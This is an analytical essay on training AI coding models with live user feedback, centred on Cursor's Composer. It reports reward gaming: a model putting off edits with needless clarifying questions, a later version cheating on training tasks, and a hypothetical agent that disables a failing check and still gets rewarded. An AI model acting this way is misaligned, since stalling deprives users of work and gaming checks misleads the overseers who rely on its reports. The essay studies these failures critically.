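The data are missing not at random, and here the model's own behavior determines which data are missing. The complaint formula has no term for this, because the data are lost after the user has responded. A programmer may notice the failure and write an angry message, but the company discards the example, so *f* rises while the recorded failures fall. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples. A broken call scores −1, which is less than the score for a real attempt at a hard task.

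The other exploit was harder to recognize because it resembled good behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Programmers often want such questions when a request is vague, but Cursor's reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking and start editing. If Cursor had not intervened, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring the model and changed the reward until the share was stable.

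In this case, needless questions replaced bad edits. Cursor can record when a user deletes a bad edit, but a needless question leaves nothing to delete, so *r* falls to zero for that signal even if the user is annoyed. Programmers could still complain in the chat, but only if they saw the question as a fault rather than as caution.

The same problem makes it harder to interpret the gains in Cursor's A/B test, where more edits survived and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. If Cursor measures survival as a share of all edits, a model can raise it by avoiding difficult ones. For example, if 80 of 100 edits survive and the model stops making ten risky ones, five of which would have survived, the share rises from 80% to 83%, but users get five fewer useful edits. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against this explanation, because programmers who wanted an edit and got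 a question would probably have objected.

### Do real users expose gaming?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live feedback gives a model more to exploit, because any step from data collection to reward can contain a mistake. They argue that real users are more likely than a benchmark to expose these exploits, and that each one reveals a flaw developers can fix.

For ordinary programming, this is a good argument. Programmers typically react to a suggested edit within an hour, can run the code, and have to fix whatever is broken. Few other users of AI can check an answer so quickly and reliably, or have such a strong reason to do so.

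The argument also depends on a large condition. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and both of the exploits they describe happened because the reward did not. People report a behavior as a bug only after somebody recognizes it as one, so a company can list only the exploits it has found.

Users clearly raised the alarm only in the GPT-4o case, after the model had done well in an A/B test with other users. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, not through complaints. Meta's researchers discovered the goodbyes by reading replies while heart reactions were increasing. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company used automated monitoring tools to find new forms of cheating by a later version,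 Composer 2.5, on artificial training tasks.

How far users can be relied on depends on how soon a failure shows and who pays for it.

| Use | When a failure shows | Who bears the cost | Likely feedback at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | Within minutes | The programmer | A deleted edit or an annoyed message |
| Code with a security flaw | After months, if at all | Often the program's users | An edit that survives |
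| Advice on a quarrel | Late or never | The user and the other person | A thumbs-up |
| A companion chatbot that encourages dependence | Gradually | The user | Frequent returns |
| A long task without supervision | At the end or later | The user and sometimes others | One verdict on hours of work |

Optimizing on user feedback works especially badly for companionship, because the usual signs of satisfaction can be misleading. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. But a company that treats frequent use as a sign of satisfaction would count these people among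 its most satisfied users.

Frequent retraining makes late discoveries less useful. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, a fault that users discovered after a day would come from a model that was already four versions out of date, or 33 versions after a week. The report could still help engineers find the cause, but by then the company might have rewarded the same fault many times.

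Coding is moving toward the weaker end of the table. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours and return to the user less often. They argue that this will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That may be true when a program plainly works or fails, but a larger result gives the user more to check, and the user may rely on the agent's own summary.

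A single verdict also gives little information about the steps that led to it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that, in simulated training on long tasks, the final reward applies to everything the model wrote. If developers use a customer's approval in the same way, an agent that disables a failing check and delivers a program that seems to work will be rewarded for disabling the check.
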